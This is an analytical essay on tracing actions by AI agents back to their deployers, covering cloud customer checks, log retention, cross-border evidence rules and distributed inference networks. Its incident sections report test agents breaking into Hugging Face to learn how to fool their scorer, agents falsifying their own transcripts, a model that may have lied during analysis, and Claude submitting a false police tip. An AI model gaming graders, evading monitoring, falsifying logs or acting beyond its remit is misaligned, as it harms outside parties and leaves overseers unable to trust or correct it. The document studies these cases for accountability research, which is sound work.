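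Egan and Heim's best argument for regulating through cloud providers is that a provider can end access at any time. Once a chip has been exported, the seller can't take it back or control how the buyer uses it, and the buyer can combine it with other chips. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider can see how much each customer uses and switch a customer off. Under the proposal, a regulator could direct the provider to do so.

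The scheme covers training models, and Egan and Heim explicitly leave running finished models for later work. They do mention agents in a footnote, where they imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more compute, perhaps to copy itself. They recommend making sure that whoever obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity. An agent is not a legal entity, so it would need a cooperative human, a company or a stolen identity. This footnote is more relevant to attribution and shutdown than the threshold is.

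### The Commerce Department's rule of January 2024

The US government came close to requiring cloud providers to check their customers. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a proposed rule published on 29 January 2024, covered "infrastructure as a service", including free trials. The term means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software.

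The rule set out two main duties for providers. Under the first, every US provider would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment, and the IP addresses used to manage the account. It would also verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Providers could use any method that gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. The department decided not to ask for national identity numbers because it considered this unduly burdensome.

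The second duty was to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. The department left the technical definition of such a model for later because it expected to update the definition often.

President Trump ordered the identity checks on January 19, 2021. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI extended them to foreign resellers and added the training reports. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The rule therefore would not have required providers to verify a purely American customer, and they would have recorded whatever name the customer gave.

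The department had already heard objections in 2021, when it asked for early comments. Some commenters thought that the checks would fail because malicious hackers know how to avoid them. Most worried about the cost. Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers if the US government could restrict their accounts, which the rule also provides for. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* reported a backlash from executives at Amazon and other companies. According to the article, cloud companies argued that sophisticated attackers would easily fool them with fake identities, while the White House insisted that the checks were crucial for disrupting hackers who work from rented servers.

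Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules before the end of that year, but the department did not issue them. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*), removing the basis for the training reports and the reseller duties. Trump's own 2021 order is separate, so the department could in principle still finalise the checks on foreign customers. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*), and the department doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn it.

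### Bills on remote access to chips

Congress has since concentrated on a gap in export controls. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that US law controls the export and transfer of advanced chips, but generally not their remote use. Data centres in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East can therefore import the chips and rent them to customers in China. In a statement from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), the Senate sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act complain that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has no authority to require a licence for such rentals.

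The act would give BIS that authority. The House took up the bill on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) and passed it that month. At the end of July it was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields thought Congress might add it to the annual defence bill instead. If it is not law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as they did after an earlier version stalled in 2024.

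Even if the act passes, BIS would have to decide which chips, countries and uses it covers. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief that supports the idea, finds the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The act does not impose a general duty to check customers, but providers could hardly comply without knowing who their customers are. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* calls a strong KYC programme the "starting point" for compliance.

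Egan and Heim hoped for an international body for compute modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, but nothing like it seems to exist yet. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which creates duties for the company that develops the model. It doesn't require compute providers to check anyone's identity.

| Measure | What triggers it | Would it cover one agent on one rented GPU? |
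|---|---|---|
| Full check proposed by Egan and Heim | Training on the scale of GPT-4 | No |
| Identity checks proposed by the Department of Commerce | Any account with a US provider | Yes, but the provider need not verify a US customer |
| Training reports proposed by the Department of Commerce | A foreign customer training a large model | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled chips by a foreigner | Only if BIS chose to cover it |

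### Training thresholds and running agents

A compute threshold designed for training is poorly suited to running agents. Common estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. One Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> in a year at full speed. An agent with an H100 to itself would therefore take more than 600 years to reach a threshold set at GPT-4's training compute.

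A thousand replicas of an agent, each running on one chip, could reach the threshold in about eight months if one customer rented all the chips and they were never idle. Training a large model requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them, which is why Egan and Heim expect providers to notice such orders even before the work begins. Replicas don't need to be connected, so their owner can divide the order among many accounts and providers without slowing them down. This makes structuring, or splitting an order to stay under the threshold, much easier for agents than for training.

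Many agents don't need a GPU. An agent program that sends its prompts to a model company can run on a cheap, ordinary server, and the server's provider will see nothing unusual. The model company also has an account for the customer, but selling answers from a ready-made model is probably not "infrastructure as a service" under the Commerce definition, because the customer isn't running software on the model company's machines.

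A threshold low enough to catch an agent on a single GPU would also catch students, small businesses and people rendering videos, making it a rule for all accounts. Governments can use checks on large users to find out who is building powerful models, while investigators can use checks on all accounts to get a name after something has gone wrong. Egan and Heim suggest combining the two, with a light check for everybody and a full one for the largest users. The light check is the relevant one for most agents.

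Commenters told the Commerce Department in 2021 that providers normally ask customers for an email address and a payment method already. A rule requiring the light check would therefore mainly make these records more uniform, require providers to keep them, and get someone to verify at least some of the names.

### How the link to a person is lost

Even a properly verified name may belong to a shell company, which does little except hide its owners and has troubled banks for years. The Commerce proposal would have made providers identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. Five partners with 20% each would avoid the ownership test, and a hired director could pose as the person in control. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal requirement for companies to disclose their owners, which began in January 2024, would help. In March 2025, however, FinCEN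 exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider can't count on a government list of who owns a Delaware company.

When compute is resold, the cloud provider may know the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, US resellers would have had to run their own checks, and a US provider would have had to end its relationship with a foreign reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller wasn't checking its customers. This is sensible because it gives providers a reason to care whether their resellers run checks. But the department could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, since only the providers have that information. A reseller's customers can also resell, and each additional resale makes it more likely that someone has skipped the check.

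Resellers also sell access to the models themselves, sometimes illegally. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about a rise in attacks by AI agents since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its explanation that the attacks have become cheap because hacking software is widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. If an attacker buys access from such a reseller, the model company's records lead to the reseller's account, or to the owner of an account the reseller stole.

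The NCSC's remark is good evidence that attackers use resold access. As quoted, it doesn't show how common this is, or whether resellers get their accounts by theft, under false names, or by breaking the terms of genuine contracts. The NCSC's explanation also includes open models, which limit what stricter customer checks by model companies can achieve. An attacker who can't buy access to a proprietary model can run an open-weight one on a rented machine, and then only the machine's owner has a customer to check.

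A stolen account, like a stolen signing key, points investigators to the victim, and the provider's check makes this false attribution more convincing. A check made when the account was opened can't detect a later theft. Continuous monitoring might, for example if an accounting firm suddenly rents twenty GPUs from an unfamiliar IP address. But a thief who runs only one small agent on a busy company's account may never noticeably change its bill.

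A customer's payment often identifies them better than the form they fill in. A provider that accepts bank cards benefits from the bank's own check of who holds the card. If the customer pays from a crypto wallet, an investigator can sometimes trace the money to an exchange that checked the buyer's identity, but this takes time. Egan and Heim would treat an unclear source of funds as a warning sign that could lead to a customer losing access. However, their scheme was for customers spending tens of millions of dollars, and a small provider has little reason to turn away somebody who pays 50 dollars in advance.

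Finally, a customer can avoid these checks by using a provider abroad. The Commerce rule would not have covered foreign providers, or even the foreign subsidiaries of American ones. The Remote Access Security Act could reach further, because a data centre in another country could need a US licence to serve certain customers if its chips are subject to US export controls. But the Act's sponsors are concerned with Chinese companies training AI, and BIS seems unlikely to use it to find out who is running a purchasing agent in Germany. Some networks of machine owners can't check customers because they don't have customer accounts.

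An agent trying to obtain compute for itself could use any of these routes, and it would need to find only one provider with weak checks.

### Cost, privacy and displacement

The Commerce Department estimated that checking a new account would take a manager about 20 minutes and cost $39. That is trivial for a company spending millions on chips, but a student who rents one GPU for an afternoon may pay less than that for the rental. The department estimated that the checks would cost the whole industry between $78,000 and $71.5 million a year, a wide range because it didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 firms or 1,837. Even for the higher figure, it assumed that each firm opens only 1,000 accounts a year that need checking, which looks very low for a company of Amazon's size, although large providers would automate much of the work.

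The loss of privacy is harder to measure. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that customer checks would not let the government see what people do in the cloud, and compares them to bank checks, which it doesn't regard as surveillance of customers' finances. A provider can indeed record a name without reading any files, but the comparison with banks is less reassuring, because banks also examine customers' transactions and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim's scheme would also have providers watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose, relying on billing data and the way the chips are connected. This is partly because some providers now offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data.

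Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may move to countries with weaker rules. Journalists and dissidents, who may have good reasons to rent a server anonymously, would be among the first to leave. Attribution would become harder because US authorities would lose the customer records that American providers keep today. They would also lose any influence over whether the provider cuts the customer off.

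How much strict customer checks would help depends on who is responsible for the agents that cause trouble. Businesses that deploy an agent carelessly mostly give their real names and pay by card, so a provider can often identify them from an ordinary invoice. Professional criminals can get around the checks by buying a stolen account. Strict checks would make the most difference for people between these groups, who would use a false name if nobody asked for proof but wouldn't go to the trouble of forging documents. There are probably quite a few of them, but nobody has measured how many.

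This favours requiring all providers to keep basic records, and to verify a customer's identity when there is reason for doubt, such as payment in cryptocurrency, resale or a sudden jump in use. The Commerce proposal similarly let providers adjust their checks to the risk. Verifying every customer would cost much more, and most of those checked would not have been hiding their identity.

### What a check would reveal about the example agent

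The manufacturer in Brazil has an IP address that belongs to the server firm in Germany. If the firm checked its customer properly, its records contain the name of the Delaware company, a contact address, and the IP addresses used to manage the server. If the manufacturer could get the firm to disclose these records, it would know whom to ask about its steel. The storage company in Singapore may have the same name on file, which would help confirm the customer's identity.

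The Commerce rule would not have guaranteed any of this. The German firm is not a US provider. Even if it were, it would have had to verify the Delaware company's name only if the company, a US customer, had a foreign beneficial owner or resold the server to a foreigner. If the company had signed up with a disposable email address and paid from the agent's crypto wallet, the firm might have nothing useful to disclose.

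A correct name would identify only the customer who rented the server, not the agent that placed the order, and it might not lead to a person. Delaware doesn't require a new company to name its owners in its founding documents, so the public record may give only the address of a firm that accepts legal papers for thousands of companies.

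## Logs and tracing an action back to its source

An investigator who knows the customer's name still needs records from the time of the order to show that an agent on the rented server placed it, and why. Computers constantly write such records, called logs. But each party logs only what passes through its own machines, usually for billing or fixing faults.

### What each party can record

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) points out that an agent's deployer can generally see all of the agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only what the agent sent to that tool. The deployer could also store everything the agent received, but may choose not to out of respect for users' privacy. But the manufacturer is still trying to find the deployer, so it has to start with records that others hold.

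| Who holds the record | Billing and network records | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's mail server | Address of the server that delivered the email, time of arrival | The order |
| Email service, if the agent used one | Account, time and address of each login | The agent's other emails |
| Server firm in Germany | Customer's name, invoices, which IP address the customer had and when | Whatever the program wrote to its rented disk, if the firm can read it |
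| Machine owners who ran the model | Wallet that paid, time, amount of text processed | Prompts and answers, if anyone stored them |
| Storage company in Singapore | Customer's name, time and address of each access | The agent's notes, possibly encrypted |
| Crypto exchange, if the company bought its coins at one | Customer's name, wallet that received the coins | None |

Billing and network records can show who communicated with whom, when, and how much data they exchanged, but not whether a model decided to buy the parts or a person typed the order. Prompts and outputs can show this, but they take up more space, contain more secrets and are usually deleted sooner. German tax law requires the server firm to keep its invoices for eight years. Model companies have commonly deleted business customers' prompts after about 30 days, and many firms keep network logs for only days or weeks.

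Short retention is enough for harms that people notice quickly, such as a delivery of unwanted steel. Chan and colleagues also describe an agent that recruits staff over a long period. Its bias might show only when somebody reviews many hires together, and by then most of the prompts would have been deleted.

### Matching one log with another

An investigator usually matches entries in different logs by time and IP address. When it is 22:30 on 3 March in São Paulo, it is 02:30 on 4 March in Germany and 09:30 in Singapore, so a log that omits the time zone can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Clocks also drift. If a model host handles 50 requests a second and its clock may be up to two seconds ahead of or behind the mail server's, 200 requests could match a single emailed order.

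IP addresses are unreliable identifiers because a cloud company may reassign one within minutes, and a mobile network may assign the same one to hundreds of customers at once. To tell those customers apart, an investigator needs the port number, which distinguishes connections that share an address. The IETF has recommended since 2011 that servers log the port along with an accurate time, but many log only the address.

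Encryption hides the content of a message from everyone between the two ends of the connection. The server firm may see that the program sent 40 kilobytes to a mail server at 01:30 UTC, but it cannot read the order. If the Delaware company encrypted the agent's notes before storing them, the storage company cannot hand over a readable copy. Encryption doesn't hide invoices, so it is often easier to learn whose agent it was than why it acted as it did.

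### Tracing the example agent's order

The manufacturer begins with the email's header, where each server that handled the message added a line. It can trust the line its own server added, but a sender can forge the earlier ones. The trusted line gives either the German server's address or the address of an email service, whose login records should lead to the German server. The server firm then looks up which customer had that address at that minute. If the firm's records are accurate, the manufacturer learns the Delaware company's name after two or three steps.

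Finding the cause of the order takes more work. The program's log, on the rented disk in Germany, should contain the model's request to send the email, which would show whether the model asked for the parts or the program garbled a smaller order. If the model asked for them, the next step is to find the prompt, which the machine owners may never have stored. The prompt probably included notes from Singapore. If one of them contains a false claim that the company is short of parts, the storage company's version history could show when the note was added and from which address. Payments from the wallet would confirm that the model was running at the time, and an exchange might be able to link the wallet to the company.

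Suppose this full explanation needs records from five holders, and each holder independently still has its record with probability 0.8. The chance that all five do is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33. The two records that are enough to find the company's name both survive with probability 0.64. For all five records to survive 80% of the time, each holder would have to keep its record about 96% of the time. Backups would raise the five-record chance from 0.33 to 0.59 if each missing record had a 50% chance of a substitute elsewhere, because each record or its substitute would then be available with probability 0.9.

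In practice the losses are correlated. If all five holders delete their logs after 30 days, a manufacturer may find everything if it complains in the first week and nothing if it complains in the second month. The Delaware company could also delete both the program's log and the notes, and it has the most reason to do so.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best real-world test of tracing so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both companies published accounts, and OpenAI let outside investigators read its logs.

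Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several warning signs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived machines. The company closed the flaws the agents had used, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected computers. It could do this without knowing who was attacking because the systems were its own. It guessed that the attacker's software was based on a tool for security research, but it did not know which model was involved, or even whether it was a commercially hosted model or an open-weight one.

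The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through a machine rented by an uninvolved customer of Modal, a cloud company. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from that machine. These logs were some of the best evidence, but few victims can count on recovering an attacker's logs from somebody else's machine. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face combined these logs with its own to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Many of the commands were encrypted, and Hugging Face deciphered most of them using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands.

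According to OpenAI's August technical report, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but let it continue. After another alert on 5 July, they took a compromised internal server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed two days later, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

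The discovery began with an alert on 19 July about different activity, inside OpenAI's network. Investigators traced that activity to an account on another company's storage service, where agents had left files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face, seven days after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. It reported that its own investigation had also found the storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

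These agents had no identifier that outsiders could check, but the stolen credentials accidentally served as one because both companies had a record of the same strings. Either company's records alone would have been much less convincing, since an attacker's files can mention many innocent companies. OpenAI had also made tracing harder by giving many of its tests the same credential for the internal server, so a login record alone could not show which agent had logged in.

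OpenAI found other affected parties once it knew where to look. It first disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July, and a week later added that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much a model's host can reconstruct. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised. The entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated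 that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Hugging Face had inferred that the agents carried out the attack to steal the solutions to their test. But the agents' reasoning in the transcripts suggested that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face could not have learned this from records of the agents' actions alone.

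However, the transcripts were not entirely reliable. They had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI. Some agents had also falsified their records because they believed that the scorer would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found places where the agent had run a different command from the one shown. These were small, obvious experiments. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR could not rule out subtler cases.

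OpenAI's report, by contrast, states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless the two reports refer to different logs. METR gives a count and examples, so its account is safer to rely on for the transcripts it read.

The amount of text was also a problem. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on the analysis and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. METR found the model's work unreliable and could not rule out that the model had lied.

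OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning. It claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI already had the evidence it needed in July, and the delay occurred because nobody examined it. The example agent is a much harder case because no single company holds its program, its model's reasoning and its memory, and no company has a reputation to protect by searching them.

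### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case from 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped beforehand.

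Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police had a copy of the tip all along, but a false tip from an AI model looks much like one from a person, so they had little reason to trace it. Here too, the source was the party able to connect the tip to an AI model.

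A model's host can search transcripts on a scale that no victim could. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In its assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic states that each involved a single instance of Claude and that Claude never tried to conceal evidence. If so, Claude's transcripts are more trustworthy than those from the OpenAI incident, but Anthropic is judging its own model.

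### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

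An agent that buys machine parts is not on the high-risk list, so the duty would not cover the example agent even then. Deployers also have to keep only the logs "under their control". If an agent is split across providers, its deployer must keep its own program's log for six months but does not have to obtain a copy of what the model's host recorded.

Ordinary cybersecurity law covers more of the chain. EU rules adopted in 2024 under the NIS2 directive require cloud companies and data centres to log events such as network traffic and access to their systems, and to protect the logs from unauthorised changes. The companies must also synchronise their clocks where feasible, so that they can match one log with another. The German server firm would have to comply unless it is too small. But the rules let each firm decide how long to keep its logs, and they don't require it to record what a customer's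 agent does.

Financial firms have stricter record-keeping duties. US securities brokers must keep many of their records for three or six years, in a form that either prevents changes or records them. The card industry's security standard requires a year of audit logs, with the latest three months immediately available. An agent that trades shares or pays by card will therefore usually leave a better trail than one that pays from a crypto wallet.

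These duties leave a gap when somebody stops an agent, because restarting or wiping its machine can destroy the evidence. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully specifies what must remain available after a stop. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to access the evidence.

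### Tamper-evident and shared logs

In a tamper-evident log, every entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, so they would also have to rewrite entry 501 and everything after it. The log's owner could still do this, so the owner regularly sends the latest hash to outsiders, who keep a copy. The hash reveals nothing useful about the log's contents, but if the owner later changes anything logged before it was sent, the log will no longer match the outsiders' copy. An owner who sends a hash every hour can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries.

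The web already has a large system of this kind, called Certificate Transparency. Companies that issue website certificates submit them to public logs, and the main browsers reject certificates without evidence that they were submitted. Each log arranges its hashes in a binary tree, so proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, because 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million.

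A similar log for agents would prevent the Delaware company from quietly editing its records after the manufacturer complained. It would not have caught the false entries that METR found, because they were already false when the system wrote them. It also could not show that the owner had logged everything.

Receipts from the other party would help with both problems. The manufacturer's server could return a signed receipt for every order, and the agent's program could store it. An auditor would then compare the two sides' records, and a deployer who wanted to falsify an order would need the manufacturer's cooperation. Receipts only cover actions that reach another party, so an auditor could not use them to verify the prompt or the model's reasoning.

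It would also help if the parties labelled their records with a shared trace ID, a random number that software engineers often attach to a request and pass from service to service. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised a format for it. If the German program, the model's hosts and the storage company all logged the same trace ID for the order, nobody would need to compare clocks. This works well within a company, where one team can make every service pass the number on. Across companies, a careless or dishonest deployer can drop the number or copy one from another request, unless the agent also signs it with a key.

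### Getting records from another country

A German server company will not usually name a customer just because someone in Brazil asks. Police traditionally use mutual legal assistance, in which the authorities of one country ask those of another to collect evidence under the second country's law. The process is slow, and a US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A host that deletes prompts after 30 days would have erased them well before then.

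Brazil and Germany both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, so police in one country can ask the other to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request for it. If the request arrives in that time, the data must be preserved until the authorities decide on it. A manufacturer that goes to the police within days therefore has a much better chance of getting the data than one that spends two months sending reminders.

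Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, investigators can get data without going through a foreign government. If a US authority has a valid order, a communications or cloud provider under US jurisdiction must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The act also lets the United States make agreements under which each country's police can send orders directly to the other's providers. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, but Brazil does not.

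The EU's e-Evidence Regulation allows judicial authorities in one EU country to order data directly from a provider's representative in another. It covers any provider that offers its services in the EU, wherever the data is. Authorities can get a customer's name more easily than content or most traffic data, which generally require a judge's approval and a more serious offence. The regulation has applied only since 18 August 2026, so there is little experience with it yet.

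| Route | Who can use it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Authorities of countries that cooperate | No general deadline; often many months |
| CLOUD Act | US authorities, and those of countries with an agreement | Set by each order; a provider has 14 days to object in certain conflicts with foreign law |
| EU production order | Judicial authorities in participating EU countries | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
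| EU preservation order | Judicial authorities in participating EU countries | Provider must act without delay and keep the data for 60 days, with a possible 30 more |

Brazilian police could not use the fast routes in this table. A German prosecutor who opened a case could get the server firm's records under ordinary German law. The prosecutor might also get records from the storage company in Singapore through the e-Evidence Regulation, if that company serves European customers. The CLOUD Act would help a US prosecutor only if one of the companies holding the data were under US jurisdiction.

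These are also routes for criminal investigations. An order that nobody pays for is normally a contract dispute, so without signs of fraud the manufacturer would have to go to court itself, and the legal fees could easily exceed the price of the steel. Brazil, Germany, Singapore and the United States belong to the Hague Evidence Convention, which lets a court in one country ask for evidence from another in a civil case but sets no fixed deadline. Before a lawsuit begins, courts in Singapore can order an innocent intermediary to disclose information that identifies a wrongdoer. US federal courts can order a company in their district to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit, but this is useful only after the manufacturer has found the Delaware company.

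Voluntary cooperation can be far quicker. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their records the same day OpenAI found the credentials. Both wanted to know what had happened, but the Delaware company may not want anyone to find out.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The privacy objection to identifiers is stronger for logs of prompts, which can contain a user's medical questions or bank details in full. EU data-protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, which is hard to reconcile with keeping all logs in case of an investigation. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. The logs of an attack may also contain working passwords. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its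 own computers and saw it as an advantage that the stolen credentials in its logs never left those computers.

A host could compromise by keeping some records longer than others. For example, it could keep billing and network records for a year, since they are the most useful for finding the deployer, and delete prompts after a month unless somebody reports a problem. The billing and network records are still sensitive, because the times and addresses of a person's requests can show when they sleep or which clinic they contacted.

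Another option is to encrypt the prompts with a key that only the deployer holds, and give outsiders just the hashes. This would protect users strongly, but a deployer at fault could refuse to provide the key. A court could punish the refusal if the deployer were within its jurisdiction.

Companies also object that prompts, agent programs and models' reasoning are trade secrets. One way to address this is to let investigators read unredacted transcripts on the company's premises and let the company remove confidential material before publication, as OpenAI did with METR. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. METR judged that, apart from redactions it pointed out, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

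This arrangement depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators examined and agreed the questions with them. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its decisions about the published text. Investigators with the right of access that Perez proposes would have less reason to worry about future invitations. The manufacturer in Brazil needs only a name and the history of a single order, far less than METR needed, so a court could give it those without exposing the rest of the Delaware company's logs.

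## Networks that run one model on many owners' machines

The Delaware company's agent sends its prompts to a paid network of machine owners in several countries. How the network divides the work determines what those owners could tell an investigator and whether any of them could refuse to serve the agent. Some networks split one model across many machines, while others are markets where a customer rents a whole machine.

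### Dividing a model by layers

A large model often won't fit on a machine that an ordinary person can afford. BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, needs more than 350 gigabytes of GPU memory, but a good gaming card has 24. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes Petals, an early solution in which each volunteer's machine holds some of the model's layers.

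*Petals* (2022), the first paper on the system, explains that the user's computer first finds a chain of machines that together hold all the model's layers. It turns the prompt into lists of numbers and sends them to the first machine, which runs its layers and passes the resulting numbers to the next machine, and so on. The user's computer turns the last machine's numbers into one token (a word or part of a word). That token must go through the whole chain before the model can produce another.

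For a model the size of GPT-3, each machine passes on only about 24 kilobytes per token, so a short delay helps more than a fast connection. Borzunov and colleagues ran Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, on three machines. The model produced 2.29 tokens a second, even when they cut the connection speed to a tenth. When they raised the delay to 100 milliseconds per round trip, it produced only 1.57 tokens a second. Each token makes four one-way trips (to the first machine, on to the second and third, and back to the user), and each trip now took about 50 milliseconds longer, so a token took about 0.64 seconds instead of 0.44.

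In a more realistic test, 14 machines in Europe and North America ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens a second. At that speed, a 300-token email takes six minutes. An agent may also call its model dozens of times before it acts, and each call usually has to wait for the previous one to finish. This would be far too slow for a chatbot, but it could be fast enough for an agent that places one order a week.

Newer systems are designed to transfer data between machines less often and in smaller amounts. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, split a 30-billion-weight model among machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Each transfer between machines took 58 milliseconds, against 10 in a data centre, and transfers made up 57% of the running time. Their system, BloomBee, puts more layers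 on each machine and works on many requests at once, which lets it process up to 1.76 times as much text as earlier systems. They intend it for bulk work, such as processing large sets of documents, where nobody needs a quick reply. Another prototype, *Parallax* (2025), uses live measurements of delay to choose a new chain of machines for each request. These are all experiments, and a paid network's speed could differ a great deal depending on which owners are online.

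A model divided among many machines can be hard to interrupt. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it sent to each machine, so if one goes offline, another with the same layers can take over in the middle of an answer. Borzunov and colleagues simulated such failures with a smaller version of BLOOM and long texts. When one transfer in a thousand failed, Petals slowed from 10.7 to 7.8 tokens a second, while a system that restarted after every failure slowed from 15.5 to 0.5.

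Spare copies make the biggest difference to whether a network survives a partial shutdown. Suppose a network divides a model into ten parts, and the authorities switch off a random fifth of the machines. If only one machine holds each part, the chance that every part survives is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. If three machines hold each part, the chance is (1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>)<sup>10</sup>, or about 92%.

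### Renting whole machines without an account

Markets for whole machines avoid the delay, because all the model's layers can be in one place. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) names Akash and io.net as markets where anyone can offer or rent GPUs, with software matching the two sides. Phala and Marlin offer machines with trusted execution environments (TEEs), which hide the customer's work from the machine's owner. For most agents, renting whole machines through these markets is far more practical than dividing a model across many owners' machines.

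A customer can also buy a model's output without renting a machine. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), a speculative design for agents that carry out the wishes of the dead, cites Venice.ai as an example. Venice.ai is a real business that sells the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency and doesn't require an account. A seller like this may have no customer record to disclose except a wallet and an IP address, but it is still a company with staff and a website, so a court knows whom to address.

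| Arrangement | What one machine holds | Who can read the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Divided model (Petals) | Some of the layers | The owner of the first machine, and possibly others |
| Whole machine (Akash, io.net) | The whole model, if it fits | The machine's owner |
| Whole machine with a TEE (Phala, Marlin) | The whole model, sealed | Only the sealed program, unless it sends the prompt elsewhere |
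| Answers only (Venice.ai) | Whatever the seller decides | The seller or its hosts, unless they use a TEE |

### Checking that a stranger ran the right model

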